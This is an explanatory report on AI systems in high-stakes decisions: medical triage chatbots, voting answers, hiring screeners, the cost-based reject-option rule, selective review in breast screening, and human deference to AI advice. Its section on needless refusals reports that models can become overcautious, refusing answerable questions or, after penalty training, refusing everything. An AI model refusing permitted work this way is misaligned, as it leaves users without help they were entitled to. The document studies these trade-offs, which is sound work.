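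In January 2026 OpenAI made health advice an intended use by launching ChatGPT Health, which suggests how urgently someone should see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, it recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department. But all 64 responses came from only four cases, which covered an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. It made no such error in another 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke.

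The answer format also affects how often models under-triage. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six other models on the same four emergencies. The models under-triaged 17% of the time when they had to choose one of four letters, as in the original test, and 50% of the time when they replied in prose to messages written as a patient might write them. But every error in the prose replies was advice to get care the same day, and 60% of the prose replies told the patient to seek more urgent help depending on something they should check or report. Whether such advice is dangerous depends on whether the patient would check, which a written case cannot show.

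Newer products still miss some serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots with questions about breathing problems and examined 50 high-risk responses from each. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. The numbers are small, but a legal category such as "general chatbot" would cover all three products despite these differences.

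### Voting questions

People also use chatbots to learn about elections, although developers did not design them for that. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys finding that 10 to 15% of Americans do this.

Before the 2026 midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had the firm Dewey Digital ask seven AI services voter questions, worded exactly as in popular Google searches. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong. In 5.9% of answers, the problem could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. A third of Claude's voting answers were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

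In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Anthropic, which develops Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web version.

A chatbot that gives a voter the wrong date can cause them to lose their chance to vote. But voting is not one of the seven domains in Colorado's act, and giving a wrong date is not a decision about the voter's access to anything.

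### Small harms in large numbers

Volume can raise the stakes even if nobody uses the software in a new way. Suppose a spam filter handles 100 million messages a day and wrongly sends 1 in 10,000 of them to the junk folder. That makes 10,000 mistakes a day. If 1 in 1,000 of those mistakes causes serious harm, perhaps because the message was from a hospital calling someone in for urgent treatment, the filter seriously harms ten people a day. By comparison, triage software that rates 200 patients a day and makes a grave error in 1 in 1,000 cases harms one person every five days.

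The risk of grave harm is still only 1 in 10 million per message. If each grave harm costs the person $50,000, the expected loss is half a cent a message, far too little to justify having someone check each one. But a filter that halved the grave errors would prevent 1,825 of them a year, saving about $91 million. The total harm can therefore justify spending a lot on the system, even though each message needs only a junk folder and an undo button.

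The provider can predict its volume before launch, and the messages users move out of junk give it some idea of the error rate. The share of mistakes that are grave, 1 in 1,000, is harder to estimate. If half of the 100 million messages are junk, reviewers would have to read about five million junk messages to expect to find one grave mistake, and few users would want strangers reading their mail. Asking hospitals and other important senders which of their messages went missing would take less work and be less intrusive.

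### One screener, many employers

Shared hiring software can concentrate its mistakes on the same people. Suppose 1,000 suitable people each apply to ten employers, and each employer's screener wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants. About 1,000 of the 10,000 applications will end in a wrong rejection. If the employers use different screeners whose mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 1 in 10 billion. If they share one screener that always gives the same answer about a person, about 100 people receive all the wrong rejections and get no interviews. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so no employer could detect the difference by auditing its own results.

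Real hiring falls between these extremes, since jobs differ and employers configure software differently. But screeners can share mistakes without being identical. Experiments in *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that when several decision-makers' models share training data, the same individuals are more likely to get bad outcomes from all of them. Employers can also be worse off: *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed mathematically that if every firm adopts the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if that algorithm is the more accurate choice for any one firm alone.

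*Mobley v. Workday* could help settle who is responsible for repeated rejections by shared software. Mobley's original 2023 lawsuit alleged discrimination based on age, race and disability, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026).

Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reported in June that the judge had refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday. The company has apparently argued that California's civil rights laws do not apply to it, a position the judge called "odd" at a hearing that month, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. If the court breaks up the group behind the age claim, as Workday has asked, its members would probably have to pursue their claims separately, and a pattern across employers would be harder to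 prove. Workday also says in its defence that two companies built the disputed features on different data, which would make the features less likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

Colorado's right to human review applies to one decision at a time, so someone rejected by 100 employers would have to ask each of them for a review. Colorado also requires developers to tell every employer using covered software about its known limitations and material updates, which may do more than individual reviews. If one employer discovers a fault, it could then be corrected elsewhere, although the developer does not have to tell the applicants.

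### Colorado's rules for chatbots

As with removed videos and filtered emails, the harm from a chatbot's wrong answer can depend on who receives it. A wrong polling date does no harm to someone who has already voted, but it may keep someone who was waiting until the last day from voting. Someone writing a rule in advance cannot know which of them will receive the answer.

Colorado's exclusion for general chatbots depends on their intended use and on a usage policy that forbids using them for consequential decisions. A developer can write such a policy in one paragraph, and the users with the most at stake may never read it.

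The exclusion probably does not protect everyone who ignores the policy. Suppose a recruiter pastes fifty CVs into a chat assistant and asks for the best five. The employer could still be covered by the act, because it refers to what "a person" intends. The developer would probably owe that employer no documentation, since the developer's duties apply only if it offered the software for such decisions. The employer would then have to explain a rejection with little information about how the software produced it.

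The usage policy hardly matters to someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain. The act covers decisions about access to health care, but the chatbot has only given advice, so abolishing the exclusion would not give that person a right to human review.

A separate law, the Chatbot Safety Act, also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires chatbot operators to report annually to the attorney general, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes the main duties. Once an operator determines or estimates that a user is a minor, it must make clear that the user is talking to an AI and take steps to prevent emotional dependence. Operators also need protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

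These duties depend partly on who is using the chatbot and what they reveal, which nobody can know when the product goes on sale. But they cover only some high-stakes conversations, and they seem to offer little to an adult who has chest pain or asks about a voting deadline.

### The defence of intended purpose

People who favour legal categories can accept most of these criticisms. A developer cannot know that a particular user lives alone and has no doctor, but it knows which uses it designs and advertises its product for, so rules based on those uses are predictable. If every possible use counted, a spreadsheet might need the same safeguards as triage software because somebody could use it to rank patients.

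Legislators and regulators can also revise the categories, and developers sometimes revise their own. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list without a new statute, provided they fall within the eight existing areas and pose a comparable risk. Anchor Change's *voters are using ai to fact check* describes OpenAI's decision to treat election information as a distinct, high-risk category. ChatGPT would get details of registration, polling places and deadlines through the organisation Democracy Works, so that it would not rely on the model's stored knowledge alone. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it could no longer plausibly describe medical questions as an unintended use.

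Revision usually comes after people have started relying on a product, so it does little for the earliest users. It would come sooner if developers had to measure what people use their products for. This seems feasible, since *CARE-Bench* cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, nearly one in five of which involved personal symptoms or conditions. A regulator could require a new assessment when a sensitive use passes a set number of conversations a month. A percentage would be a poor trigger, because 0.1% of a billion conversations is a million.

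### Judging the stakes during use

Software could also judge the stakes as a conversation develops and become more cautious as they rise. A medical chatbot would need to ask for facts that users leave out, such as whether someone with asthma can still speak in full sentences, and then recognise which facts matter.

ChatGPT Health had a safeguard of this kind, a banner offering a crisis line to people with suicidal thoughts. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it appeared erratically. In one case, a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills described only symptoms and history, and the banner appeared in all 16 responses. When the message also included normal laboratory results, which did not make the patient any safer, it appeared in none of the 16. Even if a law requires a crisis protocol, someone has to test whether it still works when irrelevant details change.

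A chatbot's stated confidence is not a reliable warning either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) collected 1,665 confidence ratings on written psychiatric cases, and 95.6% were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots had judged less urgent. Calling for help only when confidence was low would have missed all of those errors.

A detector that gives many false alarms could still be worthwhile. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 health conversations concern emergencies, and a detector catches 45 of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It would raise about 500 false alarms, or eleven for every emergency it caught. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a missed emergency does 99, the detector would cut the total harm from 4,950 units to about 990. The benefit would shrink if users learned to ignore the warnings.

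What a decision means to a particular person is harder to judge because it depends on private information. An employer using a CV screener would have to ask applicants whether they would lose a visa or a home without the job, and could use the answers to discriminate. Applicants could instead signal the stakes without explaining them. For example, a vendor serving many employers might give each applicant three requests a year for early human review, with no reason required. Applicants would have an incentive to save those requests for the jobs that mattered most to them.

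## When a system should refuse to decide and refer the case to a person

Whether software should hand a case to a person depends on the stakes, how likely the software is to be right, and the drawbacks of refusing to decide. C. K. Chow combined these three factors in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, and researchers who study when language models should say "I don't know" still build on that work.

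### Chow's rule

Let *p* be the chance that the software's best answer is right, *L* the cost of an error, and *R* the cost of refusing, which includes the reviewer's time and any harm from the delay. If the software decides, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If it refuses, the cost is *R*. It should therefore decide when (1 − *p*) × *L* is no more than *R*, or equivalently when

*p* ≥ 1 − *R*/*L*

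If a spam filter's mistake does 1 unit of harm and a refusal does 0.5, the filter should decide whenever it is at least 50% likely to be right. It chooses between only two folders, so its best guess always meets that threshold and it never needs to refuse. For a CV screener, an error might do 100 units of harm and a refusal only 5, because a recruiter can read the application instead. The threshold is then 95%. In triage, if an error does 10,000 units of harm and a refusal does 100, the threshold is 99%.

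The bar rises across these examples because the cost of an error grows faster than the cost of refusing. But refusing can also be costly. If no clinician is free, a patient whom the software declines to rate may go unrated for an hour, and *R* might be 6,000, which lowers the bar to 0.4. The patient is in as much danger as before, but an uncertain rating is now better than none. If refusing would cost more than an error, the software should never refuse.

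*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a penalty for refusing that varies from case to case, so a hospital could raise the threshold on a quiet morning and lower it on a busy night. The software does not need an exact probability. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if the threshold is 0.8, the decision is the same whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96.

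The ratio *R*/*L* is the highest chance of error to accept in any one case, not an acceptable average across cases. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) nevertheless recommends it as the target error rate among the answers a model gives. Suppose a CV screener with a limit of 5% faces 900 easy applications, on which it errs 1% of the time, and 100 hard ones, on which it errs 40% of the time. If it decides them all, its average error rate is 4.9%, which is within the target. But deciding the hard applications produces 40 errors and a loss of 4,000 units, compared with 500 for referring all 100 to a person.

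### When the reviewer can be wrong too

That calculation assumes that the recruiter gets every referred case right. If reviewers make errors at a rate *h*, a referral costs *R* + *h* × *L*, and the software should refer a case only when

1 − *p* > *h* + *R*/*L*

If the recruiter never makes mistakes, the CV screener should refer any application on which its own chance of error is above 5%. If the recruiter is wrong 10% of the time, that threshold rises to 15%. In triage, the threshold is 1% if the nurses never make mistakes and 4% if they are wrong 3% of the time.

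As the stakes grow, *R*/*L* shrinks towards zero and the threshold for referral approaches the reviewer's error rate. If an error in triage cost 1,000,000 instead of 10,000, the software should refer a case when its chance of error exceeds 3.01%. At very high stakes, the software should refer a case only if the nurse is less likely to be wrong. If the software errs 2% of the time and the nurse 3%, raising the stakes never justifies a referral on grounds of accuracy, although a hospital might still want a nurse to decide for other reasons, such as keeping staff in practice.

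The relevant *h* is the reviewer's error rate on the cases the software would refer, which may differ greatly from the reviewer's overall rate. Patients who are hard for the software to assess may also be hard for nurses. But a nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating, which may not be in the software's records.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes reviewers' mistakes and their cost in a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. It proposes that organisations measure how often reviewers accept the software's errors and how often they change outputs that were right. The paper is theoretical and includes no such measurements. An organisation that sets a referral threshold without them has to guess how reliable its reviewers are when comparing them with the software.

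### Two thresholds for two kinds of error

Missing an emergency and raising a false alarm can do different amounts of harm, so the software should weigh them separately. Let *q* be the probability that a patient has an emergency, *M* the loss from a miss, *F* the loss from a false alarm and *R* the loss from a referral. If we ignore reviewer error, the expected loss is *q* × *M* for rating the patient as non-urgent, (1 − *q*) × *F* for rating them as urgent and *R* for referring them. The software should rate the patient as non-urgent when *q* is below *R*/*M*, rate them as urgent when *q* is above 1 − *R*/*F*, and refer them in between.

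If a miss costs 10,000 and a false alarm 500, the thresholds move as nurses become busier:

| Cost of a referral | Rate as non-urgent | Refer to a nurse | Rate as urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (a nurse is free) | Below 1% | 1% to 80% | Above 80% |
| 400 (nurses are busy) | Below 4% | 4% to 20% | Above 20% |
| 6,000 (no one is free) | Below about 4.8% | Never | Above about 4.8% |

The middle range is lopsided because sending someone back to the waiting room requires much stronger evidence than marking them urgent. When nobody is free to review a case, the range disappears and the software uses the single threshold *F* / (*F* + *M*), as it would if it could not refer cases at all.

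Few organisations could fill in such a table with confidence. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that designers usually do not know the error costs in practice. It describes an alternative that caps the share of cases the software may refuse, either overall or separately for each class. A hospital may find it easier to agree that nurses can recheck one patient in ten than to agree on a figure for the harm of a missed heart attack.

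### Calibration and limited reviewers

Chow's rule works only if the software's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that it is right in about 95% of the cases to which it assigns a 95% chance of being right, and likewise at other levels. Suppose triage software reports a 99% chance of being right for each patient in a group but is right about only 95% of them. It meets the 0.99 threshold and decides these cases itself, at an expected cost of 500 per patient, when a referral would have cost 100. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), earlier work by Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are very inaccurate.

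Overconfidence is easy to repair if the software still gives its wrong answers lower scores than its right ones, because the designer can use past cases with known answers to set a higher threshold. But no threshold can catch errors made with complete confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests software that judges AI outputs and escalates when unsure. On one benchmark, the judge was at least 90% confident in 1,155 judgements and wrong in 24 of them. Those 24 made up 21% of all its errors, and a rule that escalated only judgements below 90% confidence would have missed all of them. General chatbots may be worse, since they stated high confidence every time they underrated an emergency in the psychiatric triage test.

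A threshold chosen on past cases may also fail on new ones. *DelistBench* (2026) tests how well language models with web search can fill gaps in a database of corporate events. For one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, a threshold meant to keep errors among automatically accepted records to 5% resulted in a 6.8% error rate on fresh records. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* proposes that designers choose the threshold on one set of cases, check it on another, and not relax it after seeing the errors. If no threshold meets the limits, the software should not decide alone.

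The rule also depends on having enough reviewers for every case the software refers. Suppose an emergency department rates 200 patients a day, the rule refers 50 of them, and nurses can recheck only 20. The other 30 wait, so a referral does more harm than the hospital assumed. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves for language models that a fixed budget for handling needless refusals is equivalent to a penalty on each one. By the same logic, the hospital should raise *R* until the software refers only about 20 patients, the ones for whom a recheck is worth most.

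Cutting referrals from 50 to 20 lets through fewer extra errors than one might expect, because errors are concentrated in the most doubtful cases. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the trade-off Chow derived, in which each further refusal removes fewer errors than the last.

### Who gets referred

A system can refuse to decide more often for some groups than for others, because its predictions tend to be less certain for kinds of people who are rare in its data. Suppose 900 applicants have conventional careers and 100 have unusual ones, and a CV screener refers 5% of the first group and 30% of the second. It refers 75 people in total, and 30 of them have unusual careers, though that group is only a tenth of the pool.

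Whether a referral harms people with unusual careers depends on what happens next. If a recruiter reads the 75 applications carefully the same day, these applicants get better treatment than everyone else. They get worse treatment if their applications wait a week while interview slots fill, even though the software never scored them badly. An employer that audits only the software's scores will miss this. It also needs to compare how often each group is referred, how long its members wait, and how many of them get an interview.

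The opposite problem is harder to see. Suppose the screener reports 95% confidence for all 1,000 applicants, but is right about 97% of the conventional ones and 77% of the others. It is right about 95% overall, so it looks perfectly calibrated, and a bar of 0.95 refers nobody. The second group gets no extra review despite having nearly eight times the error rate. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found a related pattern in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021). On five datasets of images and text, letting models refuse could improve average accuracy on the remaining cases while widening the gaps between groups, and accuracy fell for some groups. Checking calibration separately for each group would reveal the problem if the groups were large enough and the right answers were known, but they aren't known for applicants who were never interviewed.

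### Do language models refuse more when errors cost more?

A chat assistant has no fixed list of outputs with a probability attached to each, so developers often rely on the model itself to decline when it is unsure. But the tests they use to measure progress discourage this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, examined ten influential tests of language models and found that nearly all gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model could gain points by guessing but not by declining to answer. Most of the researchers work or have worked at OpenAI.

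On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got more questions right than its GPT-5-mini, 20.6% against 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions. If each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test scores errors. A right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *k* points. The model does best by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds

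*k* / (1 + *k*)

Chow's rule applies here too. If the penalty for a wrong answer is *k* points, a wrong answer scores 1 + *k* points less than a right one, and a refusal scores 1 point less. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above 1 − 1/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 points, and 90% for 9 points. With no penalty, as in most tests, the model should always guess.

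The team tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, the models refused more often as the stated bar rose, but still not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by refusing every question.

Other experiments found almost no response. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 points, and models still answered nearly everything. Telling them to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer changed little. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 leading models on mathematics, medicine and science questions, and the models typically refused less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% wrong. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) included a condition in which right answers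 scored nothing and wrong ones lost a point, so refusing was always best, yet models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions. They also refused some questions when wrong answers carried no penalty, so a general eagerness to answer does not fully explain the problem.

Models seem to have usable information about their own uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, when given no threshold, tended to refuse when its confidence fell below about 39%, and refused more when the researchers told it to use a higher threshold. Having to convert a penalty into a threshold might explain why models respond better to a stated threshold, though Kalai and colleagues got similar results from the two wordings in a small comparison. The difficulty of the questions and differences between models may matter more.

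One remedy is for developers to apply the threshold outside the model, as Wang and colleagues did using each model's stated confidence. On a very hard exam with high penalties, GPT-5-nano's average score rose from −0.688 to −0.004, on a scale where refusing every question scores 0, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.517 to −0.169. Every model they tested improved, but none reached zero, because the stated confidence was too high.

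The other remedy is to penalise errors during training. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with a small model and difficult mathematics problems. With a penalty of 10 points, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75% and refusals rose from almost none to 34%. On logic puzzles, however, a penalty of 20 points produced a model that refused everything. A single model trained to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt did so only weakly, so a developer might need separate models for casual questions and medical ones.

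A more capable model is not necessarily better at recognizing when it should decline to answer. Lei and colleagues tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which a model should decline because they lack information or rest on a false premise. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on the answerable questions, at 75%, but declined 62% of the others. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62% of the answerable questions correctly and declined 92% of the others, and it had the highest overall score when the researchers weighted errors by their consequences. In four models, turning on extended reasoning raised accuracy on answerable questions by 7 to 18 points but reduced correct refusals by 9 to 24 points.

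Prompting four of the models to consider the risk of each question before answering had inconsistent effects, so a developer who wants the stakes to affect refusals should not rely on the model to weigh them. The test's measure of the stakes is rough, since other language models ranked the questions by how much harm an error would do. On a sample of 1,500, their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with that of 25 human annotators.

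However good models become, they will still need to refuse some questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because there are real questions no one could answer.

### Needless refusals in consumer assistants

Most of these tests give little or no penalty for a refusal, though refusals often burden the users of chat assistants. Lei and colleagues deduct 2 points when a model refuses a question it could have answered, because the user must then seek help elsewhere. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the confidence a model needs to justify an answer falls from 90% to 70% with this deduction. The ranking of models was fairly stable for refusal penalties between 0.5 and 4 points but changed substantially from 16 points upwards, where models that attempt more questions did better.

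How much harm a refusal does depends on what the user does next. Suppose a parent asks an assistant at night how much paracetamol to give a child. A refusal delays the parent by a minute if they then check the leaflet in the packet, but it may be as dangerous as a wrong answer if the leaflet is lost and they guess. A developer cannot know which will happen, but it can make a refusal less harmful by having the assistant say where to find the dose and which symptoms need urgent care.

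That reply is a partial answer, and Chow's rule can justify it if the developer applies the rule to each statement separately. The assistant might be 85% sure of the dose, which is not sure enough to state it, but 99% sure that the parent should check whether another medicine the child has taken contains paracetamol. It can then give that advice without stating a dose. Most current tests cannot give credit for this. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and refused is deliberately simple and leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess". *UtilityBench* counts a request for a missing fact as a refusal, although asking the child's weight may be the most useful thing an assistant can do.

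An assistant can also pass a question to another model. Mohamadi and colleagues arranged models from the most cautious to the least, and when one refused a question, the next one received it. On the logic puzzles, the chain got 88.1% right and used an average of 2.2 models per question. This works well for puzzles, but the hardest questions end up with the model most willing to guess. For medical questions, the last step should be a person or a plain refusal.

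Routing a sensitive request to a weaker model makes sense only if the provider is worried about misuse, because a less capable model gives less help to someone planning harm. For an honest user with a medical question, it means referral to a reviewer with a higher error rate, which the rule for fallible reviewers would almost never recommend. If the provider cannot tell these users apart, it could at least disclose that a weaker model is answering, so they can look elsewhere.

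### Selective review in Swedish breast screening

The best evidence that software can direct human attention well comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists normally read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10.

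AI-supported mammography screening cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. It found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, as Sánchez (2026) recounts in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The final results, published in 2026, cover interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. The gain held across age groups and levels of breast density, and both groups had the same rate of false alarms.

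Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers, from 93 cases to 82, but the trial does not establish a reduction because its confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. This narrowly meets the trial's own test that AI support was not worse by 20% or more. Sánchez adds that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, so some of the extra cancers may never have harmed anyone.

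The MASAI trial automated less than Chow's rule allows. A radiologist read every scan, and the software decided only whether a second radiologist should read it too. Because the software also marked suspicious areas, the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from choosing which scans got a second reading. It does show that a hospital can sharply reduce human review in high-stakes work without missing more cancers, provided it chooses the right scans for a second reading.

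A system cannot refer a case to a person because of a danger it does not detect. *Performance across different versions* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the share was about 45% with both versions. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of these cases would therefore not have gone to a second reader.

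A more recent Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, refers women to a better test instead of a second reader. MRI finds more tumours than mammography but needs too many resources to offer to everyone (Gudmundsson 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*). The trial used software to pick out women who had normal mammograms but appeared to be at high risk. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall 2026) reports that those who received an MRI had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure" of those who did not. In the terms of the referral rule, an MRI has a high *R* and a low *h*, so it is worth using only where the chance of a missed cancer is unusually high.

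### How many cases people would still have to review

Recent benchmarks suggest that selective review can save much work but still leaves people with a substantial share of the cases. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) concerns software that works out from a cancer patient's records when one course of treatment ended and the next began. To bring the overall error rate down to 5%, clinicians had to review 82% of patients when choosing at random, 62% when starting with the cases in which the model was least confident, and 45% when using a selection method based on the evidence in the records. The calculation sets *h* to zero by treating the clinician's answer as correct. If clinicians make mistakes, reaching 5% would take more reviews or might be impossible.

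In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the median share of cases escalated ranged from 13% to 32% across settings. In *DelistBench*, Gemini 3.6 Flash could accept 73% of records automatically with 3.7% of them wrong, and DeepSeek V4 Pro could accept 66% with 2.5% wrong. People would review the rest, about a quarter to a third of the records. *DelistBench* warns against treating these shares as real workloads, because its mix of easy and hard records is artificial.

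The error rates in *DelistBench* are low because in most of the accepted records the model correctly found that no event had occurred. But where an event had occurred, the models accepted at most 19% of the records automatically, and 44% to 71% of those were wrong.

A CV screener could have the same weakness. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable. The screener automatically rejects 700 people, 20 of them suitable, and refers the other 300 to a recruiter. Its rejections are wrong 2.9% of the time, which is within the 5% limit, but it has rejected 40% of the suitable applicants before anyone has read their CVs.

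## Whether human reviewers catch more errors when more is at stake

Referring a case to a person improves accuracy only if that person makes fewer mistakes on it than the software. People who want human review of serious decisions often expect the reviewer to make fewer, because a recruiter or nurse who knows that someone's job or life depends on the answer will check more carefully. If they are right, the reviewer's error rate should fall as the stakes rise. Researchers have tested this by giving people software that is sometimes wrong and varying the consequences of a mistake.

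### Experiments that raised the stakes

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked 52 online participants to diagnose an invented bone disease in virtual creatures built from blocks. A creature had the disease if its X-ray showed at least two symptoms. Each participant judged 40 X-rays alone, then judged them again in a different order, with advice from software that was wrong about 12 of them. For 24 participants, the disease was described as mild, and their £1.50 bonus shrank if they got fewer than 75% right. For the other 28, it was described as life-threatening, and their £4.50 bonus shrank if they got fewer than 90% right.

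After seeing the software's advice, the high-stakes group took longer over each X-ray than the low-stakes group but was no more accurate, and it accepted more of the wrong advice. When a participant's own first answer was right and the software was wrong, the typical member of the high-stakes group kept the right answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

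Participants who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer when given wrong advice, but only in the low-stakes group. Johnson describes the high-stakes participants as deferring more the longer they deliberated, but the two estimated effects almost exactly cancel, so the extra time probably neither helped nor harmed them.

The experiment was small, and its participants had learned about the disease from a short tutorial. The typical participant in each group also gave the diagnosis the highest possible rating for importance, so the warnings and the larger bonus may not have changed how serious the task felt.

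*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five larger experiments with 3,132 people in all. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI adviser nearly always got wrong. In Study 3, with 843 participants, some people earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question.

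| Study 3 | No AI advice | AI advice available |
|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know", no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Said "I don't know", money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Answered correctly, no money at stake | 28% | 11% |
| Answered correctly, money at stake | 27% | 16% |

People were more careful when money was at stake. Those who could consult the AI did so on about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right. But access to the AI had a far larger effect than the payments. Even with money at stake, people with access admitted ignorance only a fifth as often as people without it. At these payments, answering made sense only for someone at least 50% sure, yet people with access answered nearly every question and got 16% right.

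In Study 2, which mentioned the payments only once, at the start, the money had no significant effect on how often people said "I don't know". Among its participants with money at stake, access to the AI nearly doubled average confidence, from 38 to 74, while roughly halving the share of right answers. In Study 4 the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as it does in many workplace tools, and the results were much the same.

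No one could win or lose more than 60 cents, and the AI was wrong by design, so these experiments cannot show whether AI advice helps people overall. Reviewers need to notice when the evidence does not settle a case, and the experiments isolate that ability. A recruiter who cannot tell from a CV whether an applicant is suitable should say so and ask for more information, but a confident score may stop the recruiter from noticing that the CV is inconclusive.

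An earlier experiment also found that people tried harder when the stakes were higher but improved little. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had 302 crowdworkers decide whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each person judged a review alone, saw the software's verdict, which was wrong half the time, and gave a final answer. A right answer always earned 50 cents. When a wrong answer also cost them 80 cents, people spent 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus, they rushed, taking about 20 seconds on average, and their accuracy fell.

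Trying harder helps only if reviewers have something in front of them that they can check. Unaided people recognise fake hotel reviews only about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, so extra effort was unlikely to improve their accuracy much. The same may be true of the block creatures.

### Who bears the cost of a mistake

A reviewer might also have good reason not to try. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a reviewer who can either accept the software's answer or work the case out independently. Let *s* be the software's chance of being right, *r* the reviewer's chance of being right when working alone, *e* the cost of the effort, and *G* the difference to the reviewer between being right and being wrong. A self-interested reviewer accepts the software's answer when

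*s* ≥ *r* − *e*/*G*

Suppose a recruiter would be right 80% of the time if she read the CV herself, and the software is right 75% of the time. If she would give up £1 to avoid the effort of reading, and being right is worth £10 more to her than being wrong, she accepts the software's answer whenever it is at least 70% likely to be right. She accepts it in this case, although she would be right more often on her own. If being right were worth £100 more than being wrong, the threshold would be 79%, and she would read the CV herself.

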